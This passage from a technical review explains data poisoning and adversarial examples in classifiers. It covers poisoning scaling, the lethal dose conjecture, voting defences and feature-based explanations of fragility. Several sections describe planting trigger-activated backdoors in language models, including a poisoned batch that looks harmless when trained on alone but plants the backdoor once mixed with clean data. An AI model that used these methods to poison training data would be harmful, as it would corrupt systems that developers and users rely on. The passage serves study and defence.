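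A linear classifier can't set apart a small region for one group, so it may understate the importance of size. In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) ran 1,626 poisoning experiments on more flexible models. They changed the labels of existing training examples, up to two thirds of a group in the main comparisons. On average, poisoning did 22% to 89% more damage to larger models than to the smallest ones, depending on the data set. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* found the same tendency across 24 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

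However, the smallest groups were the hardest to poison at a given proportion of false labels. In a collection of internet comments, the smallest groups lost an average of only 4 points of accuracy, while a group of 314 harmless comments mentioning Buddhists lost 48 and a group of 5,541 lost 79. Model size mattered most for the middle group, which lost 2 points with the smallest language model and 82 with a larger one. Poisoning the group of 314 took about 210 false labels, compared with about 3,700 for the largest group, so small groups can still require fewer false labels per point of accuracy lost. But in groups below a certain size, the models did not extend the false labels to new members.

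Together, these studies suggest that isolation matters more than rarity. The toy file at 9 is easy to take over because no other training file is near it. If an equally rare kind of file were at 1.3, the malicious cluster would outvote anything planted there. Gupta and colleagues defined their groups by human annotations, and the networks may not have placed the members of a small group close together in their learned features. This would also explain why clusters of learned features worked so well for Jagielski and colleagues.

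### Why classifiers rely on single examples

A designer could make the filter ignore any training example without similar ones to support it. That would stop one planted file from deciding the verdict at 9, but would also make the filter less accurate on rare legitimate cases.

Suppose a fifth of all cases belong to 10,000 rare subpopulations, each accounting for one case in 50,000. In a training set of 50,000, about 37% of these groups will have no example and another 37% will have exactly one. A classifier that ignores lone examples has to guess for the groups with exactly one, which contain about 7% of all new cases. Guessing on that many cases is a large loss for a system that might otherwise be 95% accurate. In the groups with no genuine example, one planted example may be the only local evidence.

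Vitaly Feldman's "long tail" theory generalises this argument. If data contain many rare subpopulations, a classifier can reach the lowest possible error only by memorising the labels of single examples, meaning that it gets those examples right only because they were in the training set. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory by estimating how removing one training example would change a network's answers. They found memorised examples that markedly improved accuracy on similar-looking test images. They also argue that restricting memorisation, for example by compressing the network, harms under-represented subpopulations most.

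The networks also memorised outliers and mislabelled examples. During training, a rare genuine case and a lone planted one look the same, so the memorisation that raises accuracy on rare cases also lets a planted example affect the classifier's predictions.

### The lethal dose conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a general limit on how much poison a classifier can tolerate. For a given input, let n be the smallest number of clean training examples from which any learning method can reliably find the input's most probable class. They conjecture that with a training set of N examples, no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned ones for that input. They assume an attacker who knows what the clean data look like and can insert and remove examples. Beyond the limit, this attacker can reduce the classifier's accuracy on that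 input to chance.

With N = 50,000, the limit is about 100 poisoned examples for an easy input with n = 500, and about 2 for a rare or difficult input with n = 25,000. The conjecture specifies only how the limit scales with N and n, so the actual numbers could be several times larger or smaller. The reasoning is that if one training example in n is poisoned, a random sample of n examples will contain about one poisoned example, so even the smallest sample needed to learn the answer is probably contaminated.

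Wang, Levine and Feizi support the conjecture with results for three kinds of task:

- **Matching labels to known groups.** There are K classes, and the learner already knows which inputs belong together but not which label goes with which group. It needs on the order of K examples to see the relevant group. An attacker can swap two groups' labels by changing on the order of N/K examples.
- **Pure memorisation.** There are m different inputs with unrelated labels, so the learner has to see an input to know its label. This takes on the order of m examples. The training set contains about N/m copies of the target, and the attacker relabels them.
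- **Overlapping clouds.** Each of K classes is a spherical normal distribution around an unknown centre. The learner needs at least on the order of K/Δ examples, and an attacker needs to change at most on the order of NΔ/K. Δ is small when the input is almost as close to the second-nearest centre as to the nearest.

In the third task, Δ is the total variation distance between two such clouds, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. The clouds' centres are as far apart as the difference between the input's distances to its two nearest centres. If that difference is one standard deviation, Δ is 0.38, and if it is a tenth of one, Δ is 0.04. With the smaller difference, the classifier needs almost ten times as many clean examples and can tolerate only about a tenth as much poison.

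Suppose the data might come from either of two distributions, U and V, which imply different answers for the input. If their total variation distance is δ, the learner needs at least about 1/δ examples to tell them apart. An attacker can make N examples from U look exactly like data from V by changing δN of them on average. A smaller δ therefore makes the distributions harder to tell apart and the data easier to poison.

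This argument gives only a minimum for the number of examples the learner needs, and noisy labels can make the true number much larger. If one kind of file is malicious 50.1% of the time, a learner needs about 114,000 examples to guess the more common label correctly three times out of four. For a training set of a million files, N/n is about 9, but an attacker would have to relabel about 1,000 files to remove the malicious majority. A simple majority vote therefore tolerates far more than N/n poisoned examples. The conjecture seems most plausible when labels are nearly certain and the task is hard because relevant examples are scarce.

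### Splitting the training data and voting

An existing defence, Deep Partition Aggregation, comes close to the conjectured limit if the learning method it uses is good enough. It uses a fixed rule to assign each training example to one of, say, 250 groups, trains a separate model on each group and lets the models vote. A planted example is in only one group, so it can change only one model's vote.

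If 170 models vote "malicious" and 80 vote "benign", the lead is 90. Each corrupted model can reduce the lead by at most 2, so an attack must insert or remove at least 45 training examples to change the verdict. Randomised smoothing gives a similar mathematical guarantee against evasion.

More models can provide a larger lead in the vote, but each then has fewer examples to learn from. With 50,000 training images, 250 models get 200 each. If a learning method needs 500 examples to be reliable, the designer can train about 100 reliable models. A method that needs 250 allows 200 models and roughly doubles the number of planted examples the vote can withstand. Learning from few examples can make a single model trained on all the data easier to manipulate, but it helps this defence by letting the designer divide the data among more independent models.

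Wang, Levine and Feizi tested this using data augmentation, which adds automatically altered copies of the training images. With better augmentation, the models reached similar accuracy using half as many CIFAR-10 photographs, or a quarter to a third as many traffic-sign photographs. At similar accuracy, the number of planted examples that the vote could provably withstand roughly doubled for CIFAR-10 and more than tripled for traffic signs.

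The vote achieves this partly by giving up the influence of single rare examples, which Feldman and Zhang found useful. If a rare subpopulation has one genuine training example, only one of the 250 models is trained on it, and the other 249 can outvote that model. The guarantee also covers only whether the verdict changes, not whether it is correct. In one experiment, each model compared images by hand-designed features and cast no vote if it had no training image within a set distance. This limits the influence of models without nearby evidence, but it doesn't add any evidence about rare cases.

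### Can clean data outvote the poison?

In a dense region, more clean data makes an attack harder. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes language models with very large training sets hard to poison. They planted a backdoor, a rule that changes the model's behaviour only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then random gibberish.

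The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. With 100 poisoned documents the attack failed, but with 250 it worked at every size. The largest models had more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and 250 documents equalled only 0.00016% of that larger amount. The pattern was similar when the researchers fine-tuned a finished model, or trained it further on a smaller data set. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned ones needed.

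A sparse region would explain this. The clean documents do not contain the trigger, so adding more of them provides no counterexamples where the poison acts, just as adding files to the toy cluster has no effect at 9. This is consistent with the lethal dose conjecture, in which a larger N raises the limit, because the conjecture concerns the best possible defence, whereas these models had ordinary training without partitioning or voting.

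In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text alone, and the backdoor slowly weakened. They did not test whether such backdoors survive the safety training that developers normally apply afterwards. The number of poisoned examples may not be the right measure for every attack. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as 4,000 and 6,000, and concludes that the percentage matters. The same result would appear if the effect had already levelled off at 2,000 poisoned examples.

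Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that clean data can even strengthen an attack. In their simplest experiment, they fine-tuned a small network that could already recognise handwritten digits. The training data contained 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the bottom right corner and the false label 7, along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. Afterwards, the network labelled almost every patched 0 to 4 as a 7, but only 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s.

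They then added 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4, correctly labelled and without the patch. The share of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s that the network classified as 7 rose to 60.5%, while it misclassified at most 0.3% of unpatched digits as 7. Adding the same number of clean 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead reduced the share to 6.2%. The effect therefore depended more on which clean digits were added than on how many.

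In the poisoned images, the patch always appeared with a digit from 0 to 4, so either could explain the label 7. In the clean images, those digits did not have that label, so the patch was the remaining explanation. No training image combined the patch with a 5, 6, 8 or 9, so the network could classify those combinations only by generalising from other images. The clean data contained no examples of these combinations, but it changed the rule the network applied to them.

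The effect also appeared in language models. Clarke and colleagues told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time, but never anyone else. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect peaked at 59% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and disappeared when all of them were. Replacing the clean lists with unrelated instructions also eliminated the effect.

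They offer a simple regression model as a possible explanation. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the fraction of the trait that carries over to new inputs containing the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

The value q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. Clarke and colleagues chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 3%. Adding 1,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 37%, and adding 100,000 raises it to 76%. If the clean data are unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at 3%.

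The formula also caps L at 1/(1 + c/n_p), so clean data can't make up for too little poison. In the experiments, the attack needed about 500 poisoned lists even with 100,000 clean ones. The formula doesn't explain why one of the language models learned the backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists alone. But the experiments show that a developer can test a suspicious batch by training on it alone, find nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by mixing the batch with clean data.

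## Is sparse data the cause, or do models learn fragile patterns from plentiful data?

Attackers find many of a classifier's errors in sparse regions, but that doesn't explain why the classifier is wrong there. Perhaps no training example constrains the boundary in empty space, so it ends up close to real cases by accident. The training data might instead contain patterns that predict the class well but that a tiny change can reverse. Or the training method might produce a fragile rule even when the same data would support a sturdier one. Collecting more examples would help if data were missing, but not if the classifier had learned a fragile rule from plenty of data.

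### Filling the empty space

Paknezhad, Ngo and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explaining Adversarial Vulnerability with a Data Sparsity Hypothesis* that two conditions together make a network vulnerable. Most of the input space holds no training examples, and a large network has many more weights than it needs to fit its training examples. Many boundaries are therefore about equally accurate on natural cases, whether they run midway between the classes or right beside one. On this hypothesis, the ideal boundary stays as far as possible from every class.

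To test the idea, they put unlabelled points into the empty space. They copied each training image and added normally distributed noise to every pixel, with a standard deviation three times the average distance between two training images. During training, they penalised steep changes in the network's output around both these points and the real images. If the output can change only gradually between two classes, the boundary should move away from both.

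In the table, distance is the average length of the smallest change an attack found, as a percentage of the image's length, with both treated as vectors. Imagenette is a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes.

| Data set | Distance, ordinary training | Distance, penalty and added points | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, penalty and added points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20.3% | 46.3% | 98.3% | 98.7% |
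| CIFAR-10 | 1.2% | 3.3% | 91.2% | 84.0% |
| Imagenette | 0.9% | 2.2% | 87.2% | 84.9% |

The distance more than doubled on all three data sets, although accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by seven points. But these networks had both the penalty and the added points, so we can't tell from the table which of them helped. In another comparison, where every network had a stronger version of the penalty and only some had the added points, the points increased the distance by just 12% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on Imagenette.

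On MNIST they appeared to double it, from 5.6 to 10.8 times the length of the image, but these can't be the true distances. Replacing a digit with a test image of a different digit changes an accurate classifier's answer, and if the two images have similar lengths, that change is at most about twice the length of the original. Either the attack missed much smaller changes that would have fooled the classifier, as the first attack on the PDF classifiers did, or the published units are wrong.

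With the stronger penalty, adding noise between the network's layers produced larger distances on all three data sets than filling the input space did. Real unlabelled photographs worked only slightly better than noise points. So most of the benefit probably comes from smoothing the output, and the location of the extra points matters little. Taken literally, the recipe also puts these points far from the attacks. Noise that strong across the 1,024 pixels of a resized MNIST image moves a typical point about 96 times as far from its original as two images are from each other.

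The experiment does support part of the hypothesis. The training images don't fully determine where the boundary goes, and a network can often move it two or three times as far away with a modest loss of accuracy. It is still unclear why ordinary training puts the boundary so close.

### Predictive but fragile features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that networks are vulnerable because they learn real patterns that people can't see. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, so that its sign tends to match the class. It is robust if that average stays positive when an attacker changes every input, within the perturbation budget, to make y·f(x) as low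 as possible. Ilyas and colleagues call a useful feature that fails this test "non-robust".

An invented example shows how a feature can be both predictive and fragile. Suppose each of the 3,072 numbers in a photograph is on average 0.01 above some baseline in one class and 0.01 below it in the other, with independent random variation that has a standard deviation of 0.2. A single number is almost useless for telling the classes apart. But the average of all 3,072 has a standard deviation of only 0.0036, so whether it falls above or below the baseline identifies the class 99.7% of the time. An attacker can move the average to the other side of the baseline by shifting every number by slightly more than 0.01, about a third of the commonly used limit of 8/255. More training data would not stop a model from learning this feature, because the feature does predict the class.

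To find out whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only the fragile features could help a network classify images. They chose a new class for each training image, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and labelled it with that class. A photograph of a dog might be labelled a cat, though any person would still clearly see a dog. They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

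| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class determined by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%. The last row is the most surprising because every dog in that version of the training set received the same wrong label. A network that relied on what dogs look like would fit the training set perfectly and then misclassify every dog in the test set. To score 43.7%, the network must have learned the faint patterns that the alterations introduced, and those patterns must also occur in natural photographs.

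In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the fragile features. They used an adversarially trained network to rebuild the training images, keeping the features it relied on and making the rest uninformative. A new network trained in the ordinary way on these images was fairly robust. Ilyas and colleagues took this as evidence that the vulnerability comes from the data and is not tied to ordinary training.

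### How well the evidence has held up

The companion experiment held up poorly when Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated it on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. At a perturbation budget of 3/255, the network trained on rebuilt images had 42% robust accuracy, compared with 4% for an ordinary network. At 8/255 it had 2%, while the adversarially trained network had 62%. Most successful attacks at the larger budget again used fragile features, so the network trained on rebuilt images had apparently learned some from images that were supposed to contain none.

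The relabelling result is more reliable. Gabriel Goh found that when the new class is random, the altered images leak a little information about it through robust features. This leakage can't explain the result when the old class determines the new one, because robust features then lead to the wrong answer.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that a truly useful feature should help with more than one kind of learning. They made sets of images containing only robust or only fragile features and trained networks on them without labels. One method was contrastive learning, which rewards a network for representing altered copies of the same image similarly. They then measured how accurately a simple classifier could label images using what each network had learned. With contrastive learning on CIFAR-10, training on the robust images gave 79%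 of the accuracy that training on natural images gave, while training on the fragile images gave only 43%. They conclude that fragile features are shortcuts that suit one kind of training.

This description seems fair, but it doesn't refute the main argument, because a pattern only has to predict the labels for a classifier to use it and for an attacker to exploit it. The test was also biased towards the outcome, since the fragile features came from a network trained with labels and were likely to suit that kind of training best.

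### Errors that only one network makes

Preetum Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples don't involve shared features. He made altered images that fooled one network but not others trained the same way. When he relabelled these images and trained a new network on them, it learned nothing useful about natural images.

Crawford and colleagues call such examples "bugs" and measured how common they are. For each successful attack on a network, they gave the original and altered images to four more networks that differed from it only in their random starting weights. If the average output of those four hardly changed, the attack exploited a quirk of the first network. When a bug is defined as an attack that changes that average by less than a tenth of the typical difference between natural images of the two classes, bugs made up 40% of successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network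 at a perturbation limit of 3/255, 15% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255.

Bugs are also easy to disrupt. When Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to images built to fool only one network, 86% of them returned to their original class, compared with 4.5% of ordinary adversarial examples.

Different training methods reduce the two weaknesses. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a model towards weights that can change slightly with barely any increase in error. It cut the share of bugs at 3/255 from 40% to 16%. But it left the average change needed to manipulate the shared features at 0.013 per value, whereas adversarial training raised it to 0.051.

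If missing data made the position of the boundary random, networks with different random starts should make different errors, as they do with bugs. But at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, nearly all the successful attacks also fooled the other networks. Those errors presumably have a common cause, which could be in the data or in the way all the networks learn.

### What gradient training prefers

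In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) studied a problem with plentiful, unambiguous data. The cases form k clusters in d dimensions, and each cluster has a single class. The cluster centres are far apart and almost at right angles to each other. The training set contains at least k(ln d)² examples, which for 100 clusters in 10,000 dimensions is about 8,500, or 85 per cluster. A two-layer ReLU network learns from these examples by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

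Once some networks trained by gradient flow fit their training data well enough, further training provably leads them to a rule that classifies nearly all new cases correctly. But one small change, added to inputs of one class and subtracted from those of the other, provably flips nearly all their answers. The same change works on every such network that gradient flow could produce, however many units it has. An accurate network that resists much larger changes exists, but gradient flow doesn't find it.

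A simpler, linear classifier shows why. Let the cluster centres μ₁ to μₖ be exactly at right angles to each other, each of length √d, and let yⱼ be +1 if cluster j is malicious and −1 if it is benign. The classifier multiplies each centre by its yⱼ and adds the results to get w = Σ yⱼμⱼ. It labels an input x malicious if the score w·x is positive.

At the centre of cluster i, every term in the sum except its own contributes zero, because the centres are at right angles. The score is therefore yᵢ times the squared length of μᵢ, which is d for a malicious cluster and −d for a benign one. The classifier gets every centre right. The score changes fastest along w, at a rate equal to the length of w. Since w is the sum of k perpendicular pieces of length √d, its length is √(kd). The score has to change by d to reach zero, so the distance to the boundary is

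d / √(kd) = √(d/k)

With d = 10,000 and k = 100, the boundary is only 10 away from each centre. The centres are √(2d), or about 141, apart, so a boundary halfway between them would be about 71 away from each.

The attack on a malicious file subtracts 1% of every malicious centre and adds 1% of every benign one. Each of these hundred steps has length 1 and lowers the score by 100, so together they cancel the full score of 10,000. Because the steps are at right angles to each other, their combined length is only 10.

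The robust network that Frei and colleagues construct has one unit for each cluster, which computes ReLU(4μⱼ·x/d − 2). A unit outputs 2 at the centre of its own cluster and 0 at every other centre. Under the same attack, the active unit's output falls from 2 to 1.96, and the other units stay at 0 because each step is too small to switch them on. An attacker has to move the input by 50 to bring the active unit down to 0.

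When the clusters are compact, the one-nearest-neighbour rule also resists changes of order √d on these data. The training set therefore contains enough information for even a very simple method to produce a robust classifier.

### Feature averaging

In the networks that Frei and colleagues analyse, gradient training makes each unit's weights a weighted sum of the training examples to which the unit responds, with signs that depend on their labels. Malicious clusters all share one label, so their examples enter the sum with the same sign, and the result is something like the sum of the centres.

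Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved in *Feature Averaging* that when clusters are at exact right angles to each other, the weights of every unit that favours a class approach a multiple of the average of that class's centres. This feature averaging, as they call it, makes the network vulnerable to changes of order √(d/k), as in the linear example, although other networks of the same kind resist changes of order √d. The proof needs small starting weights and a number of dimensions that grows at least as fast as k¹⁰, which is far from realistic. But the same pattern appeared in an experiment with ten clusters, 3,072 dimensions and 1,000 training examples.

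Their remedy is to label each training example with its cluster and train the network to tell all k clusters apart. The network then chooses between malicious and benign by adding up the probabilities of the clusters on each side. Li, Pan and colleagues proved that, with these labels, gradient descent gives each unit the direction of a single cluster, and that the resulting classifier resists changes of order √d, the best possible.

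Finer labels don't guarantee robustness. Li, Pan and colleagues also constructed a network that identifies every cluster correctly but adds the sum of all the centres in the class to each unit's weights, and it is as fragile as a network trained on the coarser labels. Training on finer labels works because gradient descent then happens to converge to the robust solution.

They tested the idea on images by dividing the ten classes of MNIST into odd and even digits, and those of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five. Networks trained with all ten labels and then used to choose between the two groups were more robust than networks trained with only two labels. The same was true on the artificial clusters. However, a network trained on CIFAR-10 with ten labels is an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, and attacks on those succeed almost every time. If averaging is the main problem there too, the labels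 would have to distinguish much smaller groups within each class, such as dogs seen from the front and dogs seen from the side.

### When features share directions

Feature averaging merges clusters that have the same label. Networks can also merge largely unrelated features to represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. A layer with m dimensions can hold only m features at right angles to one another, but it can hold many more if their directions overlap slightly.

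If the layer represents feature i by a direction vᵢ of length 1, and the feature is present with strength aᵢ, then reading out feature j gives

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the other features. This sum is interference. It is usually small, because a natural input contains only a few features at once. An attacker can add a little of every feature whose direction overlaps with vⱼ, choosing the signs so that all the contributions add up. If n features are spread evenly over m dimensions, the best attack of this kind moves the readout √(n/m) times as far as an equally large change to feature j alone. For 100 features in 20 dimensions, the factor is 2.2.

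Feature averaging looks like the extreme case. It puts k clusters on a single direction, and the formula then gives √k, which is how much closer the boundary came when the linear classifier summed the centres. (The connection is an inference from the two sets of results, which come from different groups.)

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that the training data influence which features overlap. Features that often occur together end up nearly at right angles to each other, because interference between them would cause errors during training. Features that rarely occur together can share directions with little effect on training error.

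One study used an artificial task in which the true class of any altered input could be calculated. When the network had as many internal dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With a third as many dimensions, attacks succeeded, and their changes to the inputs closely matched those calculated from the overlaps between the network's features. Attacks also transferred between networks that had learned similar overlaps. The transfer rate was 5% when features occurred independently in the data, and 98% when strong correlations between features forced separate networks to arrange them in nearly the same way.

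The evidence from image classifiers is more limited. Stevinson and colleagues forced the ten CIFAR-10 classes through a layer with only two dimensions and used the overlaps to predict how an attack would affect the scores of classes it was not aimed at. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89, but it fell to 0.16 when the layer had ten dimensions. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't necessary, and that attacks exploit whichever weakness requires the smallest change to the input.

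Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, think adversarial examples may be caused primarily by superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has hidden units. They trained toy networks to reconstruct 100 features from 20 hidden units. When each feature occurred less often, the networks represented more features and generally became more vulnerable to attack. Adversarial training made them represent fewer. For a real image network, they had only an indirect measure of superposition. It suggested that adversarial training reduces superposition there too, but they could not reduce superposition directly to see whether robustness improved.

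They also interpret the relabelling experiment differently. On their account, a new network can learn from the altered images because these contain overlapping combinations of features that are useful in their own right. If so, the fragile pattern would come partly from how the network stores its features, and a feature could be fragile in one network and robust in another.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to connect the two accounts using a similar toy network. It had 30 strong features, with values up to 6, and 70 weak ones, with values up to 0.2, which stood in for fragile features. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features, while ordinary training kept all 100 features in two of the four settings. This would explain why robust networks have less superposition, since they have fewer features to store.

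The set-up makes the result less surprising, though. The attacker could change an input by a tenth of the average input length. That is about 1, or five times the largest value of a weak feature, so no network could have kept those features reliable. Dropping them also added very little to the reconstruction error, whereas dropping the fragile features of real photographs lowers accuracy.

### Where the altered input lands

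Suppose each cluster in the linear example has a radius of about 0.2, and an attacker moves a malicious input just over 10 away from its cluster's centre. The altered input is in a sparse region, with no training example within 9 of it. But the training data still supports the right answer, because the nearest cluster is malicious and the nearest benign one is about 140 away. In the toy malware filter, no training file was close enough to the query at 9 to support any verdict.

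The classifier puts its boundary in a gap, as the smoothness assumption implies it should. Along the direction w, every malicious cluster centre lies at 10 and every benign one at −10, with the boundary exactly halfway between. But this gap is only 20 wide, while the clusters are 141 apart.

This suggests that the explanations are more compatible than their titles imply. Fragile features and feature averaging explain how a classifier learns a faulty rule from dense data, and sparsity explains why training and ordinary testing don't expose the fault. This combined account is an inference, since none of these studies tests it directly. But it fits Stevinson and colleagues' argument that attacks on overlapping features will usually move inputs off the data manifold, because natural inputs don't contain the combinations of features that such attacks need.

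In each case, the training data lack a combination of features. A dog image altered to pass as a cat has the visible shape of a dog and the faint patterns of a cat. Both are common in the training set, but hardly any natural photograph has them together. The Cylance bypass similarly combined malware with text from a game. A classifier can learn each feature from thousands of examples and still have no evidence about which should count for more when they indicate different classes.

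Too little data can also be the whole cause. In the sphere experiment by Gilmer and colleagues, a suitable network needed only more training points to learn a perfect boundary. But in the clusters that Frei and colleagues studied, extra examples from the same source don't help, at least until the training set becomes astronomically large. Image classifiers seem more like the cluster case, since Stutz and colleagues found that more training images alone did little to stop ordinary attacks.

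## Must a classifier give up accuracy to become robust?

Training a classifier to resist evasion usually makes it less accurate on unaltered inputs. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended image classifiers against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. In late 2020, it listed an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% under attack, when the attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range. An adversarially trained network from 2018 had 87.1% accuracy on unaltered images and 44.0% under attack. Some researchers argue that on certain tasks every accurate classifier must be fragile, while others blame the training methods and a shortage of data.

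### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training reduces the average of the worst losses an attacker could cause:

minimise the average of max loss(x + δ, y), where δ is any change within the budget ε

Finding the worst change exactly is impractical, so the training program searches for a bad one. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure for CIFAR-10. The program starts from a small random change to the image and takes ten steps. Each step moves every pixel value by 2/255 in whichever direction increases the loss, then pulls back any value that has moved more than 8/255 from the original. The program then adjusts the network's weights using the altered image and its correct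 label. With this search, each training step takes about nine times as much computation.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a task in which accuracy and robustness provably conflict. A malware filter can illustrate it. One reliable feature is +1 or −1 and matches the true class of 95% of files. Each of 10,000 weak features averages +0.03 in malicious files and −0.03 in benign ones, with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging makes the weak features useful, as it did the faint pixel patterns in the previous section. Their mean has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. A filter that uses this mean is more accurate than one that uses the reliable feature.

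An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.06 can lower every weak feature of a malicious file by that amount. The weak features then look exactly like those of a benign file, and the filter catches only 0.13% of the altered files. The same change barely affects the reliable feature.

Write η for the average size of a weak feature (0.03 here) and p for the probability that the reliable feature is right. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if the budget is at least 2η, any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

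δ · p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the limit on robust accuracy is 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

The limit comes from files whose reliable feature indicates malware but whose weak features look benign. Some are benign files with a misleading reliable feature, which 5% of benign files have. Others are malicious files that the attacker has altered, which can be done to 95% of malicious files. The filter can't distinguish the two kinds, so it has to classify them the same way. Each percentage point of clean accuracy it loses by flagging them gains at most 19 points of robust accuracy.

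More data doesn't help, because the theorem applies even to a classifier that knows the distribution exactly. The conflict disappears only if the reliable feature is never wrong. People recognise objects accurately and small changes rarely fool them, but they may still give up some accuracy for that robustness. Tsipras and colleagues say that people make more mistakes than models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models also use fragile features that people ignore.

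### Splitting the robust error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide a classifier's errors under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of unaltered cases that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share of cases that it gets right but that an attacker can flip because they lie within ε of the decision boundary. The toy filter from the first section had no natural error on its five test files, but an attacker with a budget of 2 could flip two of them, so its boundary error was 40%.

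Their training method, TRADES, minimises

loss(f(x), y) + β · max difference(f(x), f(x′))

where f(x) is the network's output and x′ is any input within ε of x. The loss rewards correct answers on unaltered inputs, while the difference penalises the network if a permitted change affects its output. The designer sets the balance with β. RobustBench's 2020 list gives a TRADES network 84.9% clean accuracy and 53.1% robust accuracy, so it gained nine points of robustness over the 2018 network and lost two points of accuracy.

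Zhang and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a single feature between 0 and 1. The range is divided into alternating benign and malicious stripes of width ε. The Bayes-optimal classifier has a natural error of 0%, but every input is within ε of a stripe of the opposite class, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that labels everything malicious has natural and robust errors of 50% each.

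This example depends on how one defines an error under attack. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, warns that researchers sometimes appear to contradict each other because they use different definitions. The usual measure compares the classifier's answer with the original label. Another compares it with the true class of the altered input. By that second measure, the Bayes-optimal classifier makes no errors on the stripes, because an attacker who moves a file from a malicious stripe to a benign one has made it benign. The example therefore shows that the budget is too large for the task, and provides little evidence about whether accurate classifiers have to be fragile.

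### A limit for every classifier

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) derived a limit on robustness in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* that does not depend on how the classifier works. They assume that a smooth generator produces each image from a list of random, normally distributed settings. If two classes are equally common, at least 68% of the lists are within a distance of 1 of a list whose image gets a different answer, and at least 95% are within a distance of 2. With 100 settings, a typical list is about 10 from the origin, so changes of 1 or 2 are small. If the generator is smooth enough, the resulting changes to the image are small too.

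The result follows from the geometry of the normal distribution. A flat boundary through the centre keeps as many points as possible away from the boundary, but most points are still close to it. A classifier can avoid this limit only by giving nearly all images the same answer, which would make it inaccurate.

The same limit applies to the true classes, though. If every generated image belongs to one of two equally common classes, most images are also close to an image that really belongs to the other class. The theorem therefore limits how large a sensible budget can be, but an accurate classifier could still be robust within that budget. The limit also depends on the generator. If a small change to the generator's settings can transform the image, the theorem allows classifiers to resist quite large changes to the image.

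### Classes that lie far apart

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue that the trade-off isn't inherent in standard image collections. They looked for the closest pair of images with different labels in collections including Restricted ImageNet (a subset of ImageNet's classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They measured distance by the largest difference in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

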